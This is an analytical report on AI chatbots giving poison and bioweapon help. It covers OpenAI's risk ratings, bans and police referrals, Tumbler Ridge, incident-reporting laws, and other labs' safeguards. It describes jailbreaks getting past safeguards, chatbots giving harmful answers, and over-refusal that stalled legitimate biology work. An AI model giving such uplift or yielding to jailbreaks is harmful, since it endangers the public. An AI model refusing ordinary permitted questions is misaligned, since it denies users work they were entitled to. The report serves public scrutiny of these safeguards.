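
OpenAI's documents for the next models show no sign that it publicly downgraded GPT-5 in the fall of 2025. In the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published on 12 November, OpenAI said it was "continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk" in biology and chemistry and continuing to apply the safeguards. A month later, in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it gave the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 the same rating and again described the models as "on the cusp".

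OpenAI hasn't changed the biology rating in the original card either, though in April 2026 it added a section about monitoring the model's reasoning. The precautionary wording was still in place in September 2026, after the Journal's report, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks edits to companies' web pages.

OpenAI states in its November addendum, published in the same season as the alleged downgrade, that both the rating and the safeguards remained in place. If the charge is literally true, that statement is false or badly misleading. But a company's own documents can't prove what its staff concluded in private.

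### What "downgraded" might mean

The Decoder mentions the downgrade in one sentence and doesn't say what the new rating was, who chose it or why. The downgrade could have several explanations.

OpenAI may have concluded internally that GPT-5 had not reached the threshold, while continuing to treat it as High. This would be consistent with the cards, in which OpenAI said only that it was treating the model as High, never that the model had reached the threshold. Sceptics could have cited the similar scores of GPT-5 and o3. Such a decision might look like a downgrade to employees who believed the danger was real, and it would not require OpenAI to change any public document.

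The downgrade may also refer to the fast model. OpenAI's November addendum applies the High rating to GPT-5.1 without separating its two versions, but the December card lists only the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI now calls its fast models Instant, and *GPT-5.5 Instant*, its card for a 2026 model, describes that release as the first Instant model the company treats as High in both biology and cybersecurity. So the fast versions had apparently stayed below High in biology for months, although the November wording makes this less certain. If OpenAI considered a High rating for the fast model in the fall and decided against it, or narrowed a rating that had briefly covered both versions, a source could fairly call that a downgrade.

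This possibility matters because many ordinary users would have been using the fast model. It also became easier to jailbreak that winter. On a set of known jailbreaks, the share of safe responses fell from 97.6% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 87.8% for GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI attributed part of the drop to grading errors and the rest to a real decline on some requests for illicit help. The test isn't specific to biology, and none of this shows that the fast model wrote the answers the Journal described.

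OpenAI could also have relaxed its safeguards without changing the rating. The framework allows this if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, provided OpenAI announces the change publicly and stays more protective than that developer. OpenAI made no such announcement in the GPT-5.1 addendum. Relaxing the safeguards without announcing it would have broken the company's own rules, and the reports contain no accusation that it did so.

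Finally, The Decoder may have used "downgraded" as shorthand for something the Journal described more carefully. A summary of a few sentences has little room to distinguish between a model's capability, the risk that remains after safeguards, and the priority a company gives to a problem, even though one can rise while another falls.

The Journal's sources may still be right on this point, because one of them could have read a Safety Advisory Group decision that outsiders have never seen. According to Pearl, the newspaper's sources included current and former OpenAI employees. Under the framework, OpenAI documents the group's decisions, and any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation.

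The strangest part of the charge is that OpenAI lowered the rating after employees found bad answers. Bad answers are evidence that the safeguards are failing and, if the answers are accurate, some evidence that the model is capable. The framework commits OpenAI to reviewing its safeguards when it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. Such a review could have led to a lower capability rating only if it found a separate reason to think GPT-5 was less capable than OpenAI had assumed. OpenAI has not publicly given one. The record of the group's decisions from September to December 2025 would probably show whether it had one, and OpenAI could release a summary without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

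### The instruction not to refuse too often

The reported instruction from executives, that the models shouldn't say "no" too often, is easier to believe than the downgrade because it fits OpenAI's stated policy. In its June 2025 post, as Futurism quotes it, the company wrote of "enabling scientific advancement while maintaining the barrier to harmful information". The instruction would have been in line with the first of those aims.

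There is a good case for answering questions about toxins, doses and infections, which are a normal part of medicine. OpenAI lists health among the three most common uses of ChatGPT. A nurse who can't find out which symptoms suggest a particular poisoning may treat the patient later or less well. Researchers who study outbreaks need the same vocabulary as someone who wants to start one. OpenAI's own tests show that its monitoring can flag legitimate questions, since about a third of the hard conversations that the second monitor flagged were harmless. OpenAI said in the GPT-5 card that it thought refusing too much was the more likely error.

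Researchers also had few alternatives when GPT-5 came out. OpenAI was still building a programme to give vetted life scientists a less restricted version of the model, and it did not release GPT-Rosalind until April 2026. Until such a programme was running, OpenAI could accommodate virologists only by adjusting the public model, so anything it allowed them it also allowed everyone else. This makes the executives' position more understandable, but also riskier.

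The evidence for the charge of commercial pressure is weaker. The Decoder notes that critics have repeatedly accused OpenAI of putting commercial interests ahead of security, and Nolan wrote that OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent amid growing competition to build such tools. Refusals annoy paying customers, who can easily switch to another chatbot. The framework also gives the final decision on risk to leaders who also have to worry about those customers. This evidence shows a motive, but not that OpenAI acted on it, and the only reported reason for the instruction is the one about health researchers.

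The two explanations are hard to tell apart because an executive who cares only about epidemiologists and one who cares only about subscriptions would both want fewer needless refusals. If staff reported that the model was giving dangerous answers, the first would probably want to tighten the limits on those answers and leave the rest alone, which is roughly what safe completion is for, while the second might let the problem wait. The Decoder doesn't report how executives responded to the employees' findings, or whether they gave the instruction before or after hearing about them.

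OpenAI reported no biology refusal rates for GPT-5.1, which it released that fall. The model's addendum to the GPT-5 system card covers harassment, self-harm, sexual content and several other subjects, but for biology it refers readers to the original card. Outsiders therefore can't see whether the models became more willing to answer dangerous biology questions in the months when, according to the Journal's sources, executives were asking for fewer refusals.

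## Banned accounts and reports to the police

OpenAI banned the users who asked about poisons and bioweapons, but the Journal reported that the company did not notify the authorities. According to Pearl, OpenAI told the newspaper that it sends such queries to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. Either the company decided that none of these users posed such a danger, or it never assessed some of them closely enough to decide.

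### From a flag to a referral

A *referral* is a company's decision to pass a user's conversations or identity to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), posted on 28 April, gives the fullest public account of how the company makes that decision. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. When a system flags a conversation, a trained reviewer reads it along with the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, or escalate the case.

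When users break its rules badly enough, OpenAI bans all their accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Lesser violations can bring a warning or restricted access. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* page, updated in May 2026, lists severity and repeat violations among the factors the company weighs. Users can appeal, so a toxicologist who loses an account over an innocent question may get it back.

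Reporting a user to the police requires a separate judgement. OpenAI investigates a limited number of cases in more depth, rating the risk with "structured criteria" that its post doesn't spell out. It notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI can therefore ban users for what they have already done without reporting them, if they seem unlikely to harm anyone. Someone who asks for a ricin recipe out of curiosity, for example, has broken the rules but isn't about to poison anyone. Banning hundreds of people and reporting none of them is compatible with this policy, though it would be a little surprising if none of their cases came close to the threshold.

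Police can also ask OpenAI for a user's data. OpenAI (2026) says in its policy on government requests that it will hand over data in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. But police have to know about a user before they can ask, and in these cases only OpenAI knew about the users.

### A looser threshold

OpenAI drew public attention to its referrals in August 2025, in a long blog post about mental health. In a sentence quoted by Al-Sibai in Futurism, OpenAI said it "may refer" a case to law enforcement if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Many users were furious to learn that OpenAI scanned their conversations and might report them.

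OpenAI later loosened its criteria. In a letter to Canada's AI minister dated 26 February 2026, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that "several months ago" it had worked with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts to refine them. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for reviewers to find a risk of imminent violence. By April, OpenAI also said that it notifies the police when a case meets the threshold, whereas it had previously said only that it may notify them.

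In Pearl's account, the phrase OpenAI used with the Journal leaves out the word "imminent". The company may have lowered the threshold again, but the omission is weak evidence of that because Pearl was paraphrasing the Journal, which may itself have been paraphrasing a spokesperson.

The queries about poisons and bioweapons began in the summer of 2025, so OpenAI probably judged the earliest ones under the stricter criteria and those from 2026 under the looser ones. Imminence is also an awkward test for this kind of threat, because making a poison or growing a pathogen may take weeks or months, and for most of that time the danger is serious but not imminent.

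### Tumbler Ridge

The case that put the most pressure on this policy began in June 2025, when OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026), an article for a Minnesota law journal. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

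On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school, and died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack. When her name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

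In her letter, O'Leary wrote that reviewers considered a referral in June 2025 but "did not identify credible and imminent planning". She conceded that OpenAI would refer the same account under its revised protocol if it discovered it today. This suggests that OpenAI did not review old bans when it loosened its criteria. If the revision came several months before the letter, as O'Leary says, and the June account already met the new test, a second look might have led to a referral before the attack. But the account may meet the test only because of changes OpenAI made after the shooting.

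OpenAI also made new promises in the letter: to set up a direct point of contact with the Canadian police, get better at catching banned users who return, periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect violence, and work with the Canadian government on transparency about its reports to law enforcement. The April post doesn't include the number of referrals, which would be the most useful thing to publish. Altman later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not reported the account, according to CBS News (cited in OraCore's *Why OpenAI Must Stop Treating Violent Threats as a Threshold Test*).

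The victims' families sued OpenAI. The family of a critically wounded child alleges that the company had "specific knowledge of the shooter's long-range planning" and did not act on it, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Thirty more plaintiffs joined the litigation around the beginning of September, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the total at 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman. David Eby, the province's premier, blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had withdrawn from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

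OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss. Its lawyers argue that any legal action belongs in British Columbia, not California, as Proctor (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. On 21 September the province itself sued in federal court in San Francisco. It is seeking damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

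The province's most serious allegation is that safety staff recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. Its source is a group of whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post from the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson, also cites the Journal for its claim that some employees wanted to contact the police and company leadership decided against it. Both rely on the Journal's reporting, so neither adds independent support. O'Leary's letter confirms that OpenAI considered a referral and decided against it, but doesn't mention any disagreement among staff or say who made the decision.

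The chat logs would show how alarming the conversations were. According to Attorney General Niki Sharma, OpenAI has refused to share them with the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the lawsuit also claims OpenAI never delivered the reforms it promised. The claim seems too strong if it refers to the written policy, since OpenAI published the looser referral criteria in April. It could still be true of what reviewers do in practice, which outsiders can't see.

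### A threat against family members

The poison case that most resembles Tumbler Ridge is that of a user who, according to Segye Ilbo, asked about ricin in early 2026 and spoke of killing their parents. Another outlet reports only a remark that the substance could be used to harm family members. Segye Ilbo's version sounds like a plan, while the other could describe an idle comment about what a poison can do.

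If Segye Ilbo's version is right, there were several reasons to refer the user to the police. The user had named specific victims, who probably lived nearby or could at least be found, and had asked how to kill them. ChatGPT had then given a detailed answer, which made the threat more dangerous than the same words posted on social media. The case for a referral would have been even stronger if the user had also asked about buying ingredients, hiding the cause of death or when to act, described a violent argument at home, or returned with another account after the ban.

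Other facts could have suggested that the user wasn't serious, such as earlier messages about the plot of a novel or an hour of unrelated, outrageous requests. Announcing a murder is also a poor way to get a chatbot's help, so the user may have been testing the system. But the user may also have come to treat ChatGPT as a confidant and been careless. A reviewer with the whole conversation could probably have told some of these possibilities apart, but the public can't tell what the user intended.

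OpenAI's concession about Tumbler Ridge makes a decision not to refer this user harder to defend. The company now says it would report that account, even though it found no credible and imminent planning at the time. According to Segye Ilbo, the ricin user had given a target and a means. Only the timing was missing, and OpenAI's looser criteria allow a referral without it. Unless the rest of the conversation made the threat look empty, a referral seems like the better decision, because two people's lives may have been at stake, while a mistaken referral would have led to an unpleasant and perhaps frightening visit from the police.

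The coverage doesn't say whether OpenAI considered referring this user, whether it knew which country the user was in, or when a reviewer first read the conversation.

### What the law requires

OpenAI broke no federal reporting law by staying silent. CybersecAsia notes that no federal statute obliges AI companies to report questions about making weapons, which leaves the decision to each company's own policy. California and New York have passed laws on reporting AI incidents, and a member of Congress has proposed a federal one. They differ on whether a dangerous answer that leads to no harm would count:

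| Measure | Status | Who receives the report | Usual deadline | Dangerous answer, no resulting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Not reportable |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Not reportable |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Federal bill, in committee | Secretary of Commerce | 7 days | Possibly reportable |

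*California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the most advanced models to report any "critical safety incident". The relevant part of the definition is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model gave expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon. An answer that nobody acted on doesn't qualify because it has caused no harm.

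The law also excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. If the ricin instructions matched those in a library book, the law would not cover them, even if someone used them to kill 60 people.

SB 53's emergency rule applies only to critical safety incidents. If one poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A threat to kill two parents isn't a critical safety incident. Neither was the attack in Tumbler Ridge, where eight people died and, by Van Dort's count, 27 were injured, because the total is below the threshold and the attacker used guns.

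New York's definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420*, are almost word for word the same and also require a risk of "the death of, or serious injury to, more than fifty people". The main difference is the reporting deadline, which the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* sets at 72 hours from when a developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred.

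Earlier versions of both laws might have covered more incidents. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 counted "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" as a safety incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A failed safeguard that let ChatGPT explain how to spread a pathogen through the air could plausibly have met that test even if no one was hurt. The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* then replaced that text with the narrower version. An analysis for the California State Assembly records a similar amendment, which limited some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm".

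The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) comes closest to covering the conversations in the Journal's report. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in June, and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce with no other sponsors, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). One category of reportable activity is a capability that could speed up work on biological or chemical weapons by "providing uplift to actors that would not otherwise possess such capabilities". This describes what a model can do, so OpenAI might have to file one report about GPT-5 but not one for each user. Even that report might not be required, because the duty applies when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that the activity has occurred, and OpenAI says it rated GPT-5 High only as a precaution.

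The bill also requires developers to report near misses, cases in which serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck prevented it. It gives "the absence of capability or intent on the part of a user" as one example of luck, so OpenAI could not leave an accurate answer on pathogens unreported just because the user turned out to be curious and harmless. But the harm must also pose a serious risk to national security or public safety, and a recipe for poisoning two people probably doesn't. OpenAI might also argue that its ban was a safeguard and had prevented the harm, but that argument would be weak if the user already had the instructions.

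Even a reportable case would go first to the Commerce Department, which could pass the information to law enforcement. The report would have to include any known or suspected "threat actor", a term that might cover the user. Courts could not use the report as evidence against the developer. That protection seems sensible, because a company that fears a lawsuit has a strong reason not to write down what went wrong. A developer that broke the law could face penalties of up to $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation counting separately.

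### Whether companies should have to report

The strongest argument for a duty to report is that OpenAI may be the only one that knows about the threat. A gun dealer or a neighbour may notice a person preparing to shoot people, but someone who asks a chatbot about ricin at home may not draw anybody else's attention. A ban can make matters worse, because the person learns that somebody has noticed and the company can no longer watch that account. Van Rootselaar came back with a second account, which OpenAI found only after eight people had died.

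Companies also have a reason to stay silent. If OpenAI had referred the ricin user, it would have had to show the police that ChatGPT had answered the question. There is no evidence that this influenced the decision, but a legal duty to report would remove the doubt. It would also give reviewers who wanted to call the police stronger grounds than an internal policy that their managers could interpret. OraCore argues for a lower and faster standard that does not require an imminent threat, and Van Dort argues for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats.

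Privacy is the most obvious objection. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI has to protect the vast majority of users who use its tools responsibly. The anger in August 2025 showed that many of them object even to a policy of reporting imminent threats. People tell chatbots about violent thoughts that frighten them, and some might stop looking for help if they expected the police to read what they wrote. The users in the Journal's report were also spread around the world, so a duty to report them to their local authorities would mean giving conversations to police forces that jail people for their opinions.

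False alarms are a more serious problem than they might seem because would-be killers are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 500 million users and one in a million, or 500 people, is planning to hurt someone. A very good monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users would flag 450 dangerous people and about 50,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. If the law punished companies for missing a threat but not for reporting an innocent person, they would probably send many of these flags to the police, who would soon learn to ignore them.

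This objection is much weaker for the cases in the Journal's report, because there were hundreds of them, not tens of thousands, and OpenAI had already judged each one serious enough for a ban. A narrow duty could require a referral only when a human reviewer confirms that a user asked for a means of killing and said whom they wanted to kill. Based on Segye Ilbo's account, this would have covered the ricin user, and it would have left out people who were merely curious about toxins. It might not have covered Van Rootselaar, since it isn't public whether she named a target, so it would supplement reviewers' judgement rather than replace it. For the remaining cases, reporting to the government how often the safeguards failed, without naming users, would provide most of the benefit with little loss of privacy.

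Dangerous users might also move to models that wouldn't refuse their requests, where nobody would review their chats or ban them. Pearl notes that people can run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own machines, and that techniques exist to remove the refusals. 이 also mentions the concern about cheap open-source models with easily removed safety features.

Some people would surely switch to another chatbot, especially the most careful and capable attackers. But the ricin user still asked ChatGPT a few months after OpenAI's widely publicised warning in August 2025 that it might call the police, and Van Rootselaar returned to ChatGPT even after OpenAI had banned her. Two cases can't show how most people would behave, and OpenAI's records wouldn't show who had left for another model. But these cases suggest that at least some dangerous people will keep using the chatbot they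 know, so a duty to report could still make a difference.

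## What Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta have said

Someone who loses a ChatGPT account can sign up for a competing chatbot within minutes, so other developers' safeguards matter almost as much as OpenAI's. The Journal seems to have reported much less about them. The Next Web's account mentions Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI mainly because of Cisco's stress test, and gives no separate results for Amazon or for xAI's chatbot, Grok. Cisco did not test Meta's models.

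Even less information is available about ordinary users. CybersecAsia mentions similar attempts to get dangerous guidance from other companies' chatbots, but doesn't name the companies. There is no figure for Claude or Gemini comparable to the "hundreds" for ChatGPT. People presumably ask every popular chatbot about poisons, so the most likely reason for the gap is that the Journal's sources knew most about OpenAI.

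### No known replies to the Journal

Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta have made no known public reply to the Journal, though the newspaper may have printed comments that the retellings left out. A company that appeared only in Cisco's results had less to answer for than OpenAI did. Amy Chang, Cisco's head of AI threat and security research, said that no developer can completely protect a model from a sufficiently persistent user, which gives these companies something of an excuse.

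AI leaders' letter to Congress about screening DNA orders was probably not a reply to the Journal's article. CybersecAsia writes that they signed it "in response", but Fortune (2026) was already covering the executives' appeal on 5 June, seven weeks before the article came out.

The other event was Anthropic's announcement on 7 August, 13 days after the Journal's report, that it was loosening the biology restrictions on Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The change was probably not a response to the report, which was about chatbots answering too many biology questions. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had spent several weeks on the change, so the work probably began before the Journal published.

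### The New York Times transcripts

The closest statements on record are from April 2026, when these companies responded to the New York Times investigation, Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. Scientists, some of whom had tested AI companies' products for catastrophic risks, gave the newspaper more than a dozen chats. The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity and asked the developers to respond. Its reporters also tried a few questions, and a standard jailbreak got ChatGPT to discuss a lethal virus.

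The Star reports that in the chats, ChatGPT modelled how particles would spread from a balloon over a city, Gemini ranked diseases by the damage they could do to livestock farming, and Claude described a new toxin for sterilising rodents. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, described another exchange in which a chatbot planned an attack on a public transit system. He had tested that chatbot before its release under a confidentiality agreement and wouldn't name its maker, so no company had to answer for the exchange publicly. The company later added some protections, which Relman considered insufficient.

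Anthropic disputed how useful the toxin recipe was. Kevin Esvelt, the MIT scientist who obtained it, thought a biologist could adapt the toxin to people fairly easily. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, replied that there was "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what someone would need to act. She added that Anthropic set its refusal thresholds aggressively, "accepting some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution."

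The distinction is a good one, because a recipe can look convincing and still fail in the laboratory, but it is hard to apply from a transcript. A biologist can spot obvious mistakes by reading. Testing whether the toxin works would mean making it, which nobody should do to settle this dispute. Outsiders can therefore only compare experts' judgements, and Anthropic's experts work for the company that made the model.

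A Google spokesperson said that the company's biology experts had reviewed Gemini's chats and found the information public and not harmful. The spokesperson added that Google's newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" questions, including a request for instructions to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic. If the answers were harmless, it isn't obvious why Google stopped giving them. The first claim may cover only some of the chats, such as the one about livestock, or Google may think that refusing does little harm when hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to ask.

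Google added in a statement to the business magazine Inc. that the answers "lack actionable specificity" (reproduced in SarkariForms' *‘Deviousness and cunning’*). This claim is harder to accept for the virus instructions, which ran to 8,000 words. The scientist who requested them said they contained errors but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent.

OpenAI's denial of any meaningful added harm was narrower than some coverage suggested. In The Star's text, OpenAI's spokesperson was talking only about the balloon example, so the denial doesn't rule out that other chats were more dangerous.

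In August 2025 police in Gujarat, India, arrested a doctor whom they accused of plotting an attack for the Islamic State group and trying to extract ricin. An investigator told the Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and from Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI said that, judging by public reports, the doctor had looked for information already available online. Google said it didn't know enough to comment.

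This is the closest of the April exchanges to the Journal's story, because it concerns a poison and someone who may have meant to use it. OpenAI's answer addresses whether the information was new. But a chatbot can help a poisoner without revealing anything secret, by picking the right source out of many or explaining a step the poisoner didn't understand. OpenAI would have to look at the doctor's conversations to judge whether ChatGPT did that here, but its reply relied on press coverage.

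xAI and Meta didn't take part in this exchange. The Times article doesn't mention either of them, so their silence there is not a refusal to comment. xAI did fail to answer Inc., as did OpenAI. Inc. had noted a January 2026 investigation by LBC, a British broadcaster, which found that Grok could produce instructions for making ricin and two poison gases. LBC's finding is closer to the Journal's main subject than most of the Times transcripts are, and xAI's answer to it would be worth having.

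### How Anthropic rates and restricts its models

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological capability. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. This threshold is close to OpenAI's definition of High. A model reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

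Anthropic has become less confident that its models fall short of the second level, CB-2. In 2025 it introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that Anthropic's tests had put that model "well below" the point at which it could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it found the judgement much less clear. In that model's system card, it concluded that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic again decided that the next version, Mythos 5.1, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said that it held this view "with some uncertainty".

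An outside review gives some reason to share that uncertainty. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the newest automated test for CB-2 that Anthropic is known to use first appeared in the Claude Opus 4.8 system card on 28 May 2026. Anthropic therefore seems to have judged Mythos 5.1 partly with automated tests it had introduced for a less capable model. It also ran tests with human participants, which take longer but are probably a better measure of whether a model can replace an expert.

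Since February 2026, Anthropic has put less weight on whether a model crosses a fixed threshold and more on regular reports about the overall risk from all its models, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of an earlier Claude system card. This is sensible when a model is close to a threshold and tests can't settle whether it has crossed it. The change also makes it harder for outsiders to say that Anthropic has broken a commitment.

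Anthropic's main safeguard is to offer the same model in two forms, Mythos for vetted organisations and Fable for everyone. Fable comes with classifiers that look for risky requests. When a classifier flags a biology question, the system passes the question to a less capable Claude model instead of letting Fable answer. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*.

When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic sent almost all biology questions to the fallback model, although it knew most were harmless. In tests, it had found that Fable 5 could give someone trying to build a bioweapon "significant uplift", including capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere. The resulting refusals became a running joke, Constantin writes, and some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

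For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules for which content the classifier allows. In its own testing, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and basic biology should now usually get through, but Anthropic still restricts dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A question about making ricin should therefore still trigger a fallback. The 85% figure doesn't show whether the classifier now misses dangerous questions more often. Checking that would require comparing the share of dangerous requests it catches under each set of rules.

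OpenAI's public model GPT-6 Astra refuses harmless biology questions slightly more often than its predecessor did, while Anthropic started its public models with a near-total block and then relaxed it. Starting with strict limits seems safer for a new model whose abilities nobody fully understands, though it hinders doctors and researchers until the limits are loosened.

The Times found a weakness in the fallback in April. When its reporters asked a newer Claude model about a microbe that attacks crops, the model declined and suggested an older version, which then discussed the microbe in detail. Sanderford said Anthropic had designed the fallback this way because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. Anthropic told Inc. that such models "would not provide meaningful uplift".

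This argument weakens as the fallback model improves. By August, Fable 5 was passing questions to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic published Opus 5's system card in July, a month after Fable 5's, though Constantin calls Opus 5 an older model. In that card, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 matches or beats Fable 5 on many tests, and treats it as CB-1. Falling back to Opus 5 can still reduce the risk if it knows less about advanced biology and refuses the worst requests itself. But Anthropic can no longer assume that the fallback model is too weak to help a novice.

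The current version, Fable 5.2, still has strong biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026). Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos through a verification programme, much as they can for trusted access at OpenAI.

### Anthropic's own misuse cases

Anthropic has also published evidence similar to the Journal's about ChatGPT. Its September 2026 misuse report covers accounts it acted against between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cases concern biology, McPhillips reported for CNN in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The users got around regional access blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. Some of the work may have been *gain-of-function* research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading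 more easily.

These users were unlike the ones the Journal described. They seem to have been doing research, and a person with a laboratory can use help that would be useless to somebody asking about ricin at home. Anthropic chose the cases itself and describes them as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse. The cases therefore can't show how often members of the public ask Claude about poisons or how often Claude answers.

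None of the biology cases involved Fable or Mythos. Fable's stronger safeguards may have worked, but Fable was available for only the last few months of the period, and people with something to hide may have preferred models with looser restrictions. Anthropic says it aimed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons, so an experienced researcher might have found those models easier to use.

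Anthropic says it shared intelligence with the authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". That is more than OpenAI did about the users in the Journal's report, though the phrase leaves Anthropic as much discretion as OpenAI had.

### Google, xAI and Meta

Google and xAI have explained their safeguards in much less detail than OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post, compares the four companies. By then, all of them were saying that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities and that safeguards kept the risk down. OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published reasonable outlines of their classifiers and decent evidence that they worked. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had published almost nothing about its own. xAI said it had "deployed filters" against weapons-related abuse but didn't explain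 what they were or how well they worked.

A company that relies on safeguards is conceding that its model might be dangerous without them. If the public can't see any evidence about those safeguards, it has to trust the company that they make the release acceptable.

The companies' policies also measure different things. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sets a capability threshold, like OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1, based on whether a model gives people with low or medium resources enough help to cause additional severe harm. xAI's August 2025 risk policy instead limits behaviour, requiring that its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests.

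A behavioural limit has the advantage of being easy for outsiders to check. But a limit of one in 20 is lenient if the same person can keep trying. If a model answers 5% of restricted requests and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 20 attempts has about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

In its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta says it will not release a model that provides significant uplift toward a catastrophic attack, and will stop developing one that would "uniquely enable" such an attack, unless it can reduce the risk. The "uniquely enable" standard differs from OpenAI's, which compares a model with the tools available in 2021. If other models can already help with an attack, a new one doesn't uniquely enable it, so Meta's threshold for stopping development could become harder to reach as the industry advances.

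In April 2026 the Times cited a new report that found Google's latest model was worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biology questions.

### Open-weight models

Almost every safeguard described so far depends on the developer running the model on its own computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers, or weights, that make it up, as Meta did with its Llama models and several Chinese companies do. When people run their own copies, the developer can't see what they ask, pass risky questions to a weaker model, or ban anyone. If it later discovers a dangerous flaw, it can publish a safer version, but the old copies will keep working.

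Two kinds of protection do come with a model's weights. People with modest technical skills can undo the first, which is training the model to refuse harmful requests. The second is filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model can't easily explain it. The developers of Evo, a model that designs DNA, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Filtering is harder to undo than refusal training, but someone who has the missing data can train the model on it. It is also hard to do for a general chatbot, because much of the biology that would help an attacker also appears in medical textbooks.

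The important decision therefore comes before release, and the developer has to test the model as an attacker might eventually use it. OpenAI did this with the open-weight models it released in August 2025. It trained a copy to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and concluded that even this version did not reach the High capability level. This is the right kind of test, because a developer learns little about what people will do with an open-weight model by testing only the version trained to refuse harmful requests. The result can still go out of date, since people may later find better ways to train the same weights.

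Some weapons developers already use private models alongside commercial ones. Anthropic describes a user in China, probably a military researcher, who used Claude to build software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences while running another model on an internal network. The case did not involve biology, but it shows the limits of a ban, because Anthropic could close the account but had no control over the other model.

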